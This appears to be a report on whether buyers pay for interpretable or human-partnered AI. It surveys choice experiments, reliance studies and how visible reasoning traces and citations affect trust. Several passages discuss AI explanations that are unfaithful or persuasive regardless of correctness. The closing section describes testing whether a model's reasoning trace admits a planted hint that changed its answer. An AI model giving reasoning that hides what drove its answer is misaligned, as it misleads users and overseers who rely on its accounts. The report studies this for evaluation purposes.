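# Interpretable and human-partnered AI: whether the market rewards it, and what certification would encourage it

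## What interpretable and human-partnered AI means, and how it could pay

An AI system is interpretable if a person can follow and check how it reaches an output. A system is human-partnered if a person steers, checks or shares the work and makes the important decisions. People who favour either property usually cite safety, fairness or accountability. But either property makes commercial sense only if buyers, users or regulators reward developers for spending money on it.

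An engineer can build an AI system that is interpretable but not human-partnered, or the reverse, though proposals for better AI often pair the two properties. A bank can run a scorecard that adds points for an applicant's years in a job, gives fewer for a missed payment, and approves everyone above a cutoff. A clerk could reproduce the result with a pencil, but no person takes part in the decision. With a coding assistant built on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), nobody can trace why the network proposed a particular line of code, but the programmer asks for the code, reads it, edits it and decides whether to keep it. A bedside risk score that a doctor adds up, questions and can overrule has both properties. A neural network that blocks card payments overnight has neither, because its owners cannot read the patterns it uses and no person takes part in the decision.

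### Following a system, and hearing an account of it

Interpretability is a property of the system. An explanation is an account of an output given to a person, and it may not match what the system computed. The scorecard's explanation does match, because its list of points is the calculation. For an opaque network, the developer has to produce an explanation separately. One common method is to change the inputs slightly and report which ones changed the output most. Another is to ask a language model for its reasons. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text before or beside the answer. The trace is itself an output and may not show how the model reached its answer, so it needs checking like any other output.

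Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what produced the output. Suppose a lender's network turns down an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation she receives cites her low income, which she may well find convincing. Someone with access to the network could test the explanation by raising the income figure and leaving everything else unchanged. If the application is still refused however high the income goes, the explanation was unfaithful. The applicant cannot run that test, and the loan officer usually can't either, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right.

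People seem to be poor judges of AI explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which readers of long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who drew more on the AI's explanations also reported relying on the system more (a small correlation, r = 0.26), while those who drew on the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. These correlations can't show whether explanations make people less critical or sceptics are simply more likely to look for evidence. Either way, developers may be tempted to favour fluent explanations over faithful ones, since fluent ones are probably cheaper to produce and may please customers just as much.

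### How much of the work a person keeps

The Oxford Internet Institute traces human-partnered design to J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. It also reports that critics object to calling this collaboration, which they say requires parties of similar status who are capable of moral responsibility, and that AI systems do not qualify. That is a fair objection to the word, and this report uses "partnered" only to describe a division of labour.

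That division comes in degrees. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the system is. An agent, in their usage, is software that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. They hold one agent and one request fixed (a report on what generative AI has done to the US economy since 2022) and vary only the user's role:

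- As an operator, the user plans the project and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises documents on request.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, divides the tasks with it and can take over any of them.
- As a consultant, the user comments and gives preferences, but the agent leads and the user may have no means of taking control.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale to rate the risk of companies' in-house agents. It describes the remaining two levels as an approver, whom the agent contacts only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer, who can only monitor.

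The first two levels are plainly human-partnered, and the consultant level arguably is. At the approver level the label starts to become misleading, because a person can have the final say without the information needed to judge what the AI proposes. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025), an essay by an MIT economist and a Google executive, describes an example from radiology. Researchers at MIT gave radiologists the predictions of an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with it. The tool offered little besides its prediction, so a doctor who disagreed could only accept that prediction or keep her own.

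Augmentation and automation describe how people use a system, whatever its makers intended. Augmentation means working with AI step by step, and automation means handing it a whole task. People can use the same chatbot for both, and usage records can show which is more common.

### Appropriate reliance

The radiologists made two opposite mistakes. They often overrode the tool when it was confident, and they often dropped their own better judgement when it was unsure. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both: accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the two failures over-reliance and under-reliance. Each has its own error rate:

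- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs that the person accepts ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance rate = right outputs that the person rejects ÷ all right outputs

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish under-reliance from over-reliance. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100 and a user accepts every answer. Her under-reliance rate is zero, her over-reliance rate is 100%, and her final accuracy is a respectable 90%. A manager looking only at results couldn't tell that she had contributed nothing.

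An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both rates matter. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it was broken down by type of input. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. They more likely made people a little more willing to agree, which helps whenever the AI is mostly right.

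*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it. Trust questionnaires are easy to run, but behavioural measures of appropriate reliance are scarcer. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that met their criteria among 729 search results, and 20 of the 22 tested novices. So developers can show that customers trust a product much more easily than they can show that this trust is justified.

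### Who pays and who benefits

Four parties have a stake in a working system: the developer who builds it, the business that puts it to use (the deployer), the user who operates it, and the person affected by the decision. In mortgage lending, these might be a software firm, a bank, a loan officer and a family.

If the system wrongly refuses the family a loan, they lose the house, while the bank forgoes its profit on one loan and may never discover the mistake, since a refused borrower has no chance to prove that she would have repaid. An interpretable system would help the family most, because they could find the mistake in their file and contest it, but the bank chooses the software. The bank's willingness to pay, the most money it would spend on the feature, reflects only its own benefits: catching some bad decisions eventually, avoiding complaints and dealing more easily with its regulator.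 Competition for borrowers or a legal duty to give reasons can make the bank value some of the family's benefit too. Without either, the developer earns very little from that benefit.

The same gap exists in workplaces, but over a longer period. An employer buying licences can count the hours saved this quarter, while human-partnered design also keeps staff in practice, a benefit that may not show for years. Autor and Manyika cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after frozen speed sensors made the autopilot disengage. The crew had little recent experience of flying by hand and could not make sense of a recoverable situation. An airline bears much of the cost of such a failure, but a company whose employees move on every few years may bear almost none of the cost of their lost skill.

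The market should work best when the same person pays for an AI, uses it and fixes its mistakes, as a freelance programmer does with her own coding assistant. But even after months of use, she may be unable to tell whether its explanations were faithful, which makes them what economists call a credence good.

### Three routes to a market advantage

Suppose an ordinary version of a product sells *q* units at price *p* and costs *C* in total to build and run, and the interpretable or human-partnered version sells *q′* units at *p′* and costs *C′*. The design pays the developer when

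*p′q′ − C′ > pq − C*.

One way interpretable or human-partnered AI could pay is through a higher price. The evidence would be buyers spending more of their own money on the version with the feature when both versions are equally accurate. If the interpretable product is also more accurate, its higher price can't be attributed to interpretability. Surveys are weaker evidence because they record stated preference (what people say they want) rather than observed preference (what they choose when the choice has consequences).

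Such AI could also pay through wider or longer use at the same price. The evidence would be higher adoption, fewer cancellations or more tasks per customer, ideally from a trial that assigns the two versions at random. Autor and Manyika give the example of the head-up display in aviation, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight and leaves the flying to the pilot. Airlines found fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots landed with these displays than when automatic systems landed the planes, and "perhaps for this reason" newer commercial aircraft include them. The example is encouraging but narrow. The airline that buys the display also pays for the tyres, and the essay gives no prices or sales figures. Heavy use is also an ambiguous sign, since over-reliance produces it too.

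The last way interpretable and human-partnered AI could pay is by letting a developer sell to buyers it otherwise couldn't, such as a hospital that will not buy a system its doctors cannot question, or a public agency whose tender has a rule on human review. The evidence would be contracts won after a product met such a requirement, or lost because it did not. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", issued by a third party, that would describe how independently an agent behaves. Such a certificate might open up sales in this way. The wording of a requirement matters because a developer could satisfy a request for "an explanation" with one that is convincing but inaccurate.

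### Tool AI, and the argument that buyers want finished work

Much of the recent advocacy for such systems calls them "Tool AI". The term apparently goes back to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. His model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to choose another. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues that governments should prevent the building of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. His chapter *Engineering the future* describes the Tool AI he wants developers to build instead. People would stay "deeply and centrally involved" and would not delegate key decisions. Where a system does act by itself, its makers would have to state a probability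 of failure and justify the estimate. He favours composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor.

Aguirre's category differs slightly from interpretable, human-partnered AI. He counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, among the unproblematic systems because it is narrow and controllable, although its neural networks are opaque. He doesn't expect the market to deliver what he wants. In a note he grants that modular, interpretable systems might take more engineering effort than single large networks, and he looks to legal limits on computing power to make the safer path the practical one. He also calls for standards and certification to keep AI products useful to their users rather than exploitative.

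The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, published a Tool AI scenario in 2025 as part of its AI Pathways project. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it from expert interviews, and Aguirre was among the contributors. In the scenario, "powerful but controllable AI systems with limited agency" supply many of the benefits people expect from more autonomous ones. Foresight's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the project's scenarios as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". A project member commented under the announcement that the experts mostly liked Tool AI as an interim stage. None of this is evidence of demand, and Foresight does not claim that it is.

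Opponents think customers will prefer AI that acts on its own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it. The essay also uses Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks, to argue that human review limits speed. If review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, then speeding up everything else without limit makes the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading system's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. As the AI improves, the person's share of the delay grows, and so does the gain from removing the person.

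In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that AI will assist workers for now, because its abilities are limited, but expect full substitutes to win in the long run. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They run Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all jobs, so the forecast also promotes their business. In the 2025 launch announcement, as quoted by Slashdot, Tamay Besiroglu measured the company's potential market by adding up wages, which come to around $18 trillion a year in the United States. Employers would pay no more than those wages for substitutes, and competition between AI suppliers could push prices far below that. Substitutes could still earn more than tools, because a supplier can charge up to the cost of an hour's labour for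 a product that replaces an hour of work, but only up to the cost of ten minutes' labour for one that saves ten minutes.

People with no automation to sell also make the claim about demand. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superhuman AI, but *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of its online supplement, argues that the leading developers build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, disputes the claim of inevitability in a reply to Mechanize, arguing that people can steer which technologies arrive first.

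Autor and Manyika reply that an automation tool has to work almost perfectly almost all the time, as a lift does, while a stethoscope or a laser level is worth buying even though it doesn't replace anyone's expertise. On that view, the market for human-partnered AI is largest where systems still fail in ways an expert can catch, and it shrinks, task by task, as they stop failing. Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 and expected AI to fall short of full automation for most of the following decade, so their case weakens if AI becomes reliable sooner. Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents. Those exceptions cover much of medicine, finance and aviation, where the best customers for human-partnered AI may be those who are not free to buy anything else.

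## What people will pay for an explanation

A buyer who is free to choose any AI product will pay extra for an interpretable one only if she values understanding it. Researchers have mostly measured that value with choice experiments, in which people pick between imaginary products that differ in several features and in price. The results suggest that consumers like explanations but would pay little for them, and usually care more about whether the system works. When one researcher offered free explanations to people making real lending decisions, about half turned them down.

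### From choices to money

People rarely buy an explanation separately, so asking them directly what one is worth encourages careless answers. A choice experiment estimates this value indirectly. A researcher might ask people to choose between an €8-a-month assistant that explains its answers and a €5 one that doesn't, then repeat the question with other prices. Over many such choices, the researcher can see how much more people will pay for explanations before they switch to the cheaper product.

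To turn the choices into money, the researcher assumes that each option has a utility, a score for how attractive it is:

*U = a × explanation + b × price + ε*

Here *explanation* is 1 if the product comes with an explanation and 0 if it doesn't, and ε covers everything about the choice that the researcher can't observe. Each additional feature adds a term. A computer finds the weights *a* and *b* that best fit the choices people made.

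Suppose, to take a made-up case, that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is −0.15 per euro. An explanation adds 0.6 to the score and each extra euro takes away 0.15, so a price rise of €4 exactly cancels the benefit:

*willingness to pay = 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = €4*

That doesn't mean everyone would pay €4. In the logit model, which most of these studies use in some form, the share of people who choose the product with the explanation is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is that product's utility minus the other's. With these weights, 65% choose it when both products cost the same, 50% when it costs €4 more and 43% when it costs €6 more.

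*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025) reports an experiment in which 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, chose between hypothetical health chatbots. Perfect accuracy had a weight of 0.940 in their choices and each yuan of monthly price a weight of −0.095, so perfect accuracy was worth about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month. Information that was very easy to understand was worth almost as much, at 9.6 yuan. However, easily understood information is not the same as an explanation of how the chatbot reached its answer.

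The method can also show what people will pay to avoid. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users to choose between subscription plans. They valued a guarantee that no human would review their conversations at $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for answers without sponsored content and $2.97 for keeping their conversations out of training. The plans didn't vary in explanations, but the result matters for human-partnered design because customers may welcome a product that keeps them involved and still object to one that involves the company's staff.

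### Explainability against price and accuracy

In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) had more than 1,000 people in Germany choose between personal AI assistants. Respondents valued explainability, but minor costs were enough to offset it, and they hardly cared about energy efficiency. In a 2021 draft, König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to produce AI with these properties and that regulation would be needed. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so few respondents can have used anything like today's assistants.

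A later study offers similar but less direct evidence. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or teaching, each described by short statements about its ethical features. Transparency ranked third of 11 principles, behind privacy and fairness, but the differences were small. By the study's weights, replacing a promise of solidarity (the least valued principle) with one of transparency would raise the share of people choosing a system from 50% to about 54%. The choices didn't include prices, so these weights don't show how much people would pay for transparency.

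Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should build in ethical features because users want them, and that doing so helps profits. But their largest group of respondents, some 47%, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, which is a problem for that argument. The researchers suggest regulatory oversight as the better approach for this group.

Health care offers the most evidence on how people weigh explainability against accuracy. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, ranked first in 17 of 30 settings. Eleven of the experiments included explainability. It ranked first in only one, with 300 people in South Africa, but effectiveness wasn't among the eight features in that experiment,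 so the result can't show that people would give up accuracy for an explanation. In an experiment with 396 Chinese patients that did include effectiveness, explainability ranked last.

In two experiments, people would pay more for human involvement than for any other feature. In an Australian study of radiotherapy, 533 members of the public would pay US$79 more for AI that assisted staff than for AI that acted autonomously. In China, 203 tuberculosis patients would pay US$3.25 more for an AI service if it included a physician. Professionals seem to value accuracy more than human involvement. When 82 Australian radiotherapy professionals traded features against time, they valued keeping accuracy at its current level at 111 minutes and having AI assist rather than act alone at 32 minutes.

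These rankings depend on the range of values the researchers chose for each feature. Zhang and colleagues point to an experiment in which accuracy ran from 60% to 100% while waiting time ran only from 0 to 30 minutes. A feature with a wider range can influence choices more, so accuracy was likely to look more important. Competing products may differ in accuracy by only a percentage point or two, in which case an explanation could sway more buyers than the rankings suggest.

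### Loan officers who declined a free explanation

The people in these surveys only imagined paying. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people whose decisions could affect real borrowers, though the explanation was free. Participants acted online as loan officers for a private American lender. Each considered two unemployed borrowers seeking $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. Chan's 2025 registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, planned for 2,500 participants. Under that plan, if the study drew a participant's response at random, that person's answers alone would determine what the lender did.

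Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two bonus schemes. According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, the neutral group received $0.50 whether or not the loan was repaid, while the lender-aligned group received $1.00 if it was repaid. Before deciding, many participants could choose whether to see the AI's risk rating and whether to see an explanation of it. Some explanations covered only the borrower's finances, and others showed that race and gender had also raised the predicted risk.

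In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the rating, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. A bonus that aligned participants with the lender made them more likely than neutral participants to look at the rating, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Chan tested whether people paid by results simply saw explanations as a waste of time. He replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, and the difference between the two bonus groups almost vanished. It also shrank when he presented the explanation as purely financial. So lender-aligned participants seem to have been specifically avoiding finding out that the profitable choice was also discriminatory, which Chan calls willful ignorance.

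Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations. When explanations revealed that race and gender had counted against a borrower, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Changes in how accurate they thought the AI was did not account for this. A loan officer who opens such an explanation has to either give up some expected profit or knowingly discriminate, so leaving it unopened lets her take the profit with a clearer conscience.

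Chan also let other participants cut the loan officers' bonuses. They took away 13.3% of the earnings of lender-aligned officers who had accepted biased recommendations, and the penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias. Lenders might be less willing to remain ignorant of bias if their customers or regulators reacted the same way.

The participants were online volunteers playing for a dollar. A career loan officer's supervisor, or the discrimination laws she has to obey, could make her more willing to look at an explanation, or more wary of leaving a record that she had looked. Still, a lender choosing software has much the same incentive as the lender-aligned group, and may least want the explanations that would most help a wrongly refused applicant.

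### Why a useful explanation can look worthless

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. They could bid real money for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

The bidding method, named after the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, gives people a reason to bid honestly. A participant states the most she would pay, and then a price is drawn at random. If her bid is at least that high, she buys at that price, and otherwise she buys nothing. Since her bid doesn't affect the price, bidding too low risks missing a bargain and bidding too high risks overpaying.

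Participants bid twice, and between bids each received a free private note about the borrower's two-year gap in employment, which the AI might have counted against him. According to the note, he had spent the gap on an accredited training programme and had not lost his job. In the 2025 registration of this experiment, *Value of AI Explanations*, Chan planned for 1,000 participants. Half would see the explanation only after their guess was final, so that only curiosity could motivate their bids. Half would get a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together.

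The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct guess earns $1 and the AI's label is equally likely to come from the employment gap or from heavy debts. Borrowers with heavy debts and borrowers with an unexplained gap both repay 20% of the time, but those who spent the gap in training repay 80% of the time.

- Before the note, the best guess is "default" whichever feature caused the label, and it is right 80% of the time. The explanation wouldn't change the guess, so it is worth nothing.
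- After the note but without the explanation, the borrower's chance of repaying is 50%, and any guess is right half the time. The participant expects to earn 50 cents.
- After the note and with the explanation, she guesses "repaid" if the cause was the gap and "default" if it was debt. She is right 80% of the time and expects to earn 80 cents, so the explanation is worth 30 cents.

To see this, she has to work out what she would do after each of the two possible explanations before she knows which one she will get. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and most participants apparently failed at it. After they read the note, their bids fell by 25.6%, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough about the gap. Bids rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan walked participants through the logic.

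This is more hopeful for developers than the first experiment, because a misunderstanding is easier to fix than a conflict of interest. It also suggests that explanations are hard to sell to the people who could use them best. Doctors and loan officers often know things about a case that the AI doesn't, and an explanation shows them when to rely on that knowledge instead of the AI's output. Developers may do better to demonstrate this on a few of the buyers' own cases than to list "explanations" as a feature.

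### Explanations that please customers, and ones that put them off

A developer also has to decide what kind of explanation to offer. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compared two main kinds. An importance ranking lists the factors that contributed most to a decision. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed it, such as "if your income had been €300 a month higher, we would have approved the loan". In two studies, 216 and 960 American respondents chose between pairs of explanations for online advertisements and loan decisions.

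Respondents generally preferred rankings to counterfactuals, although many researchers favour counterfactuals. The exception was a refused loan, where neither kind had a clear lead. That makes sense, since a refused applicant has more use for a counterfactual than an approved one, because she can use it to improve her next application. Respondents also preferred six factors to three in almost every setting. They wanted specific details for loans but general categories for advertisements, such as "sports websites" rather than the name of a particular site.

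These preferences are only a rough guide to what would sell. Respondents chose on behalf of an imaginary customer, every option included an explanation, and none had a price. And if customers prefer six reasons to three, a developer could please them by adding three that hardly affected the decision.

Explanations can also reduce sales. Blösser and Weihrauch (2025), in *That is (Data) Exploitation!*, studied personalised pricing, in which a seller uses data such as a customer's age or search history to estimate how much she will pay. Across five studies with 1,675 participants, some people saw an explanation of the data behind their price, and others saw only a notice that AI had set it. Those who saw the explanation felt that the seller was exploiting their data, which made them less willing to buy, on a measure that gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. The researchers ruled out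 the alternative that customers suspected the seller of intending to discriminate.

Both groups knew that AI had set the price, so customers were reacting to how the seller had used their data. A retailer with an innocuous pricing method might lose nothing by explaining it. One that profits from personal data has a reason to keep its explanations vague and to avoid being the first in its market to give clear ones. Blösser and Weihrauch propose a way for retailers that do go first to soften customers' reaction.

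### From experiments to real markets

For a developer setting a price, hypothetical answers may not be badly wrong in themselves. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) cites 2005 work by Murphy and colleagues for the view that valuations with and without real money at stake do not differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that choice experiments correctly predict more than 93% of choices.

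The privacy results warrant more caution. More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Her $11.20 a month also looks high relative to the value of the whole product. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimated that in March 2026 the median American adult would want $11.40 to give up AI chatbots for a month. The comparison is loose, because the mean was far higher ($124.50) and the two surveys covered different populations. Still, it seems unlikely that a typical user would pay almost as much for one privacy guarantee as she would want for giving up the chatbot for the month. Zou treats her figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

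Surveys probably overstate demand for explanations in other ways too. A choice experiment draws respondents' attention to a feature that shoppers may never notice. The description also implies that the explanation is genuine, which real buyers usually can't check, so researchers have run experiments on certification labels.

On the other hand, the stakes in most of these studies were small or imaginary, and people may value explanations more when they could lose their home over a decision. Zou found something similar for privacy, where people valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The samples are also narrow, consisting largely of online panels and patients, and very few respondents buy software for a business.

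None of these experiments sold the same AI model with and without explanations for real money, but *PRISM-X* (2026) used a method that could be adapted to do so. Participants talked to four AI assistants and then bid for a weekly subscription to each. One assistant was chosen at random, and a participant who had bid at least the cost of providing it paid that cost and got access. If two of the assistants differed only in whether they explained their answers, the difference between the bids for them would be the price premium for explanations.

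Explanations could bring in customers by making them trust a product, even if those customers won't pay extra for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents. Among 2,429 responses about a one-off payment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something (odds ratio 1.45), as were people who preferred more automation (1.43). The second result is less encouraging for human-partnered design. Among those willing to pay, neither trust nor a preference for automation predicted how much they would pay. If that pattern is causal, a developer whose explanations increase trust should expect more customers at the ordinary price.

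## How visible reasoning affects trust and judgement

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and let users read all of it. OpenAI had been selling a similar model, o1, since 2024 but showed only a summary of its trace. Less than three weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI began showing more of the reasoning of its newer model, o3-mini.

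Users still got a rewritten version of the raw trace. OpenAI explained that an extra step removed unsafe content, simplified complicated ideas and could translate the text into the user's language. It said that following the reasoning would give people more clarity and confidence in the answers. Some users had complained that the earlier summaries lacked the detail to show where an answer had gone wrong, and some still wanted the original text. Users were also paying for words they couldn't read, since developers charge for reasoning at the same rate as for answers, as Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues point out in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026).

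OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold raw traces, since a competitor can train its own model on them (a form of distillation) and cheaply gain some of the same ability. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, mentioned this risk in a public question-and-answer session days before the change, but acknowledged that expert users wanted to see more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) accepts both this risk and the dangerous information that traces sometimes contain as legitimate reasons to keep raw traces private.

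The episode is only modest evidence that visible reasoning attracts customers. R1 was also free to use, cheap for software developers and available to download, so its traces can't be the only reason it was popular. But OpenAI evidently thought its users cared enough about visible reasoning to justify showing more of it.

The leading American developers have since made summaries the norm. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what appear to be summaries. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman were still urging developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text. Full traces are available mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

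### More trust, but no better answers

Fernandes and colleagues tested what people gain from seeing a summary of an AI's reasoning or the full trace. They gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with an AI chatbot to help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

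| What people saw | Correct out of 10 | Own estimate of score | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | How interesting the AI was to use (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 | 0.73 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 | 1.31 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust the AI more, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and find it more interesting, but didn't improve their scores. People who saw summaries took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, though some of that time went on extra questions about the reasoning.

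The full-trace group scored about half a standard deviation lower than the answer-only group. Someone who copied the AI's answers would have scored 5, and the full-trace group scored less than half a point above that. One participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". In written comments, 35% of the full-trace group described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of those who read summaries.

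The length of the traces may not explain all of this. OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the first two groups, but its full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller open-weight model for the third. That model may write less readable reasoning, and the button may have mattered too. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because both came from the same model.

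People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Those who found the AI more interesting overestimated themselves more. If a developer chose between designs by measuring satisfaction, summaries would easily win, even though they had not helped anyone solve a problem.

### Explanations that persuade

Many people turn to AI for questions they couldn't answer themselves, and then the explanation may be all they have to go on. Palod and colleagues recreated this situation with 125 high-school graduates, who judged AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They were in five groups, each with a different kind of explanation:

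| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The second column shows the over-reliance rate. People who read the full trace accepted far more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. This result is more favourable to traces than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. With 25 people per group, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point advantage of arguments for and against could easily be due to chance.

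The ratings of the explanations are more worrying. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full trace. But a different model, assigned to defend the answer, had written that argument afterwards, so it had no connection with the AI's own reasoning. Participants found it the most informative explanation of that reasoning, and those who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

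People can notice bad reasoning when the subject is familiar. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people an AI's answers to simple factual questions, along with its reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning contained a deliberate error, and sometimes it ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. In one example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning starts by placing Miami in California.

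Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The closing sentence had a larger effect. Participants accepted 96% of answers when it expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt, although the reasoning was otherwise the same. Such a sentence is useful if the doubt matches the AI's actual error rate, but a developer can easily add a confident one to every answer. Participants who rejected the Miami answer because of its reasoning rejected a correct answer, so spotting a flaw doesn't always lead to a better decision.

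It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when the participant clicked a button. Each of those groups had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

### Citations, opened and unopened

Readers can check citations without understanding how the AI works, so citations should be a better aid to judgement than visible reasoning. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (AAAI, 2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues attached zero, one or five citations to a commercial chatbot's responses. People trusted responses with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the responses less. Checking may have exposed poor sources, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. If few people check, a developer can gain trust by adding irrelevant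 citations.

Real sources can still help. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones. The finding about inconsistencies is a little uncomfortable for developers, because removing contradictions from an explanation would make it look more professional but give users less warning of a wrong answer.

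### Testing a trace with a planted hint

A careful reader can catch a mistake that appears in a reasoning trace, but not an influence that the trace omits. Researchers test language models for such omissions by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it.

The test starts with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers C. The researcher then asks the same question with an extra line, such as a remark that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the remark has probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention it. The score is

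*faithfulness rate = changed answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed*

If hints change 200 answers out of 1,000 and the trace mentions the hint in 80 of those, the rate is 40%. The other 800 answers don't count, because a trace doesn't need to mention a hint that made no difference.

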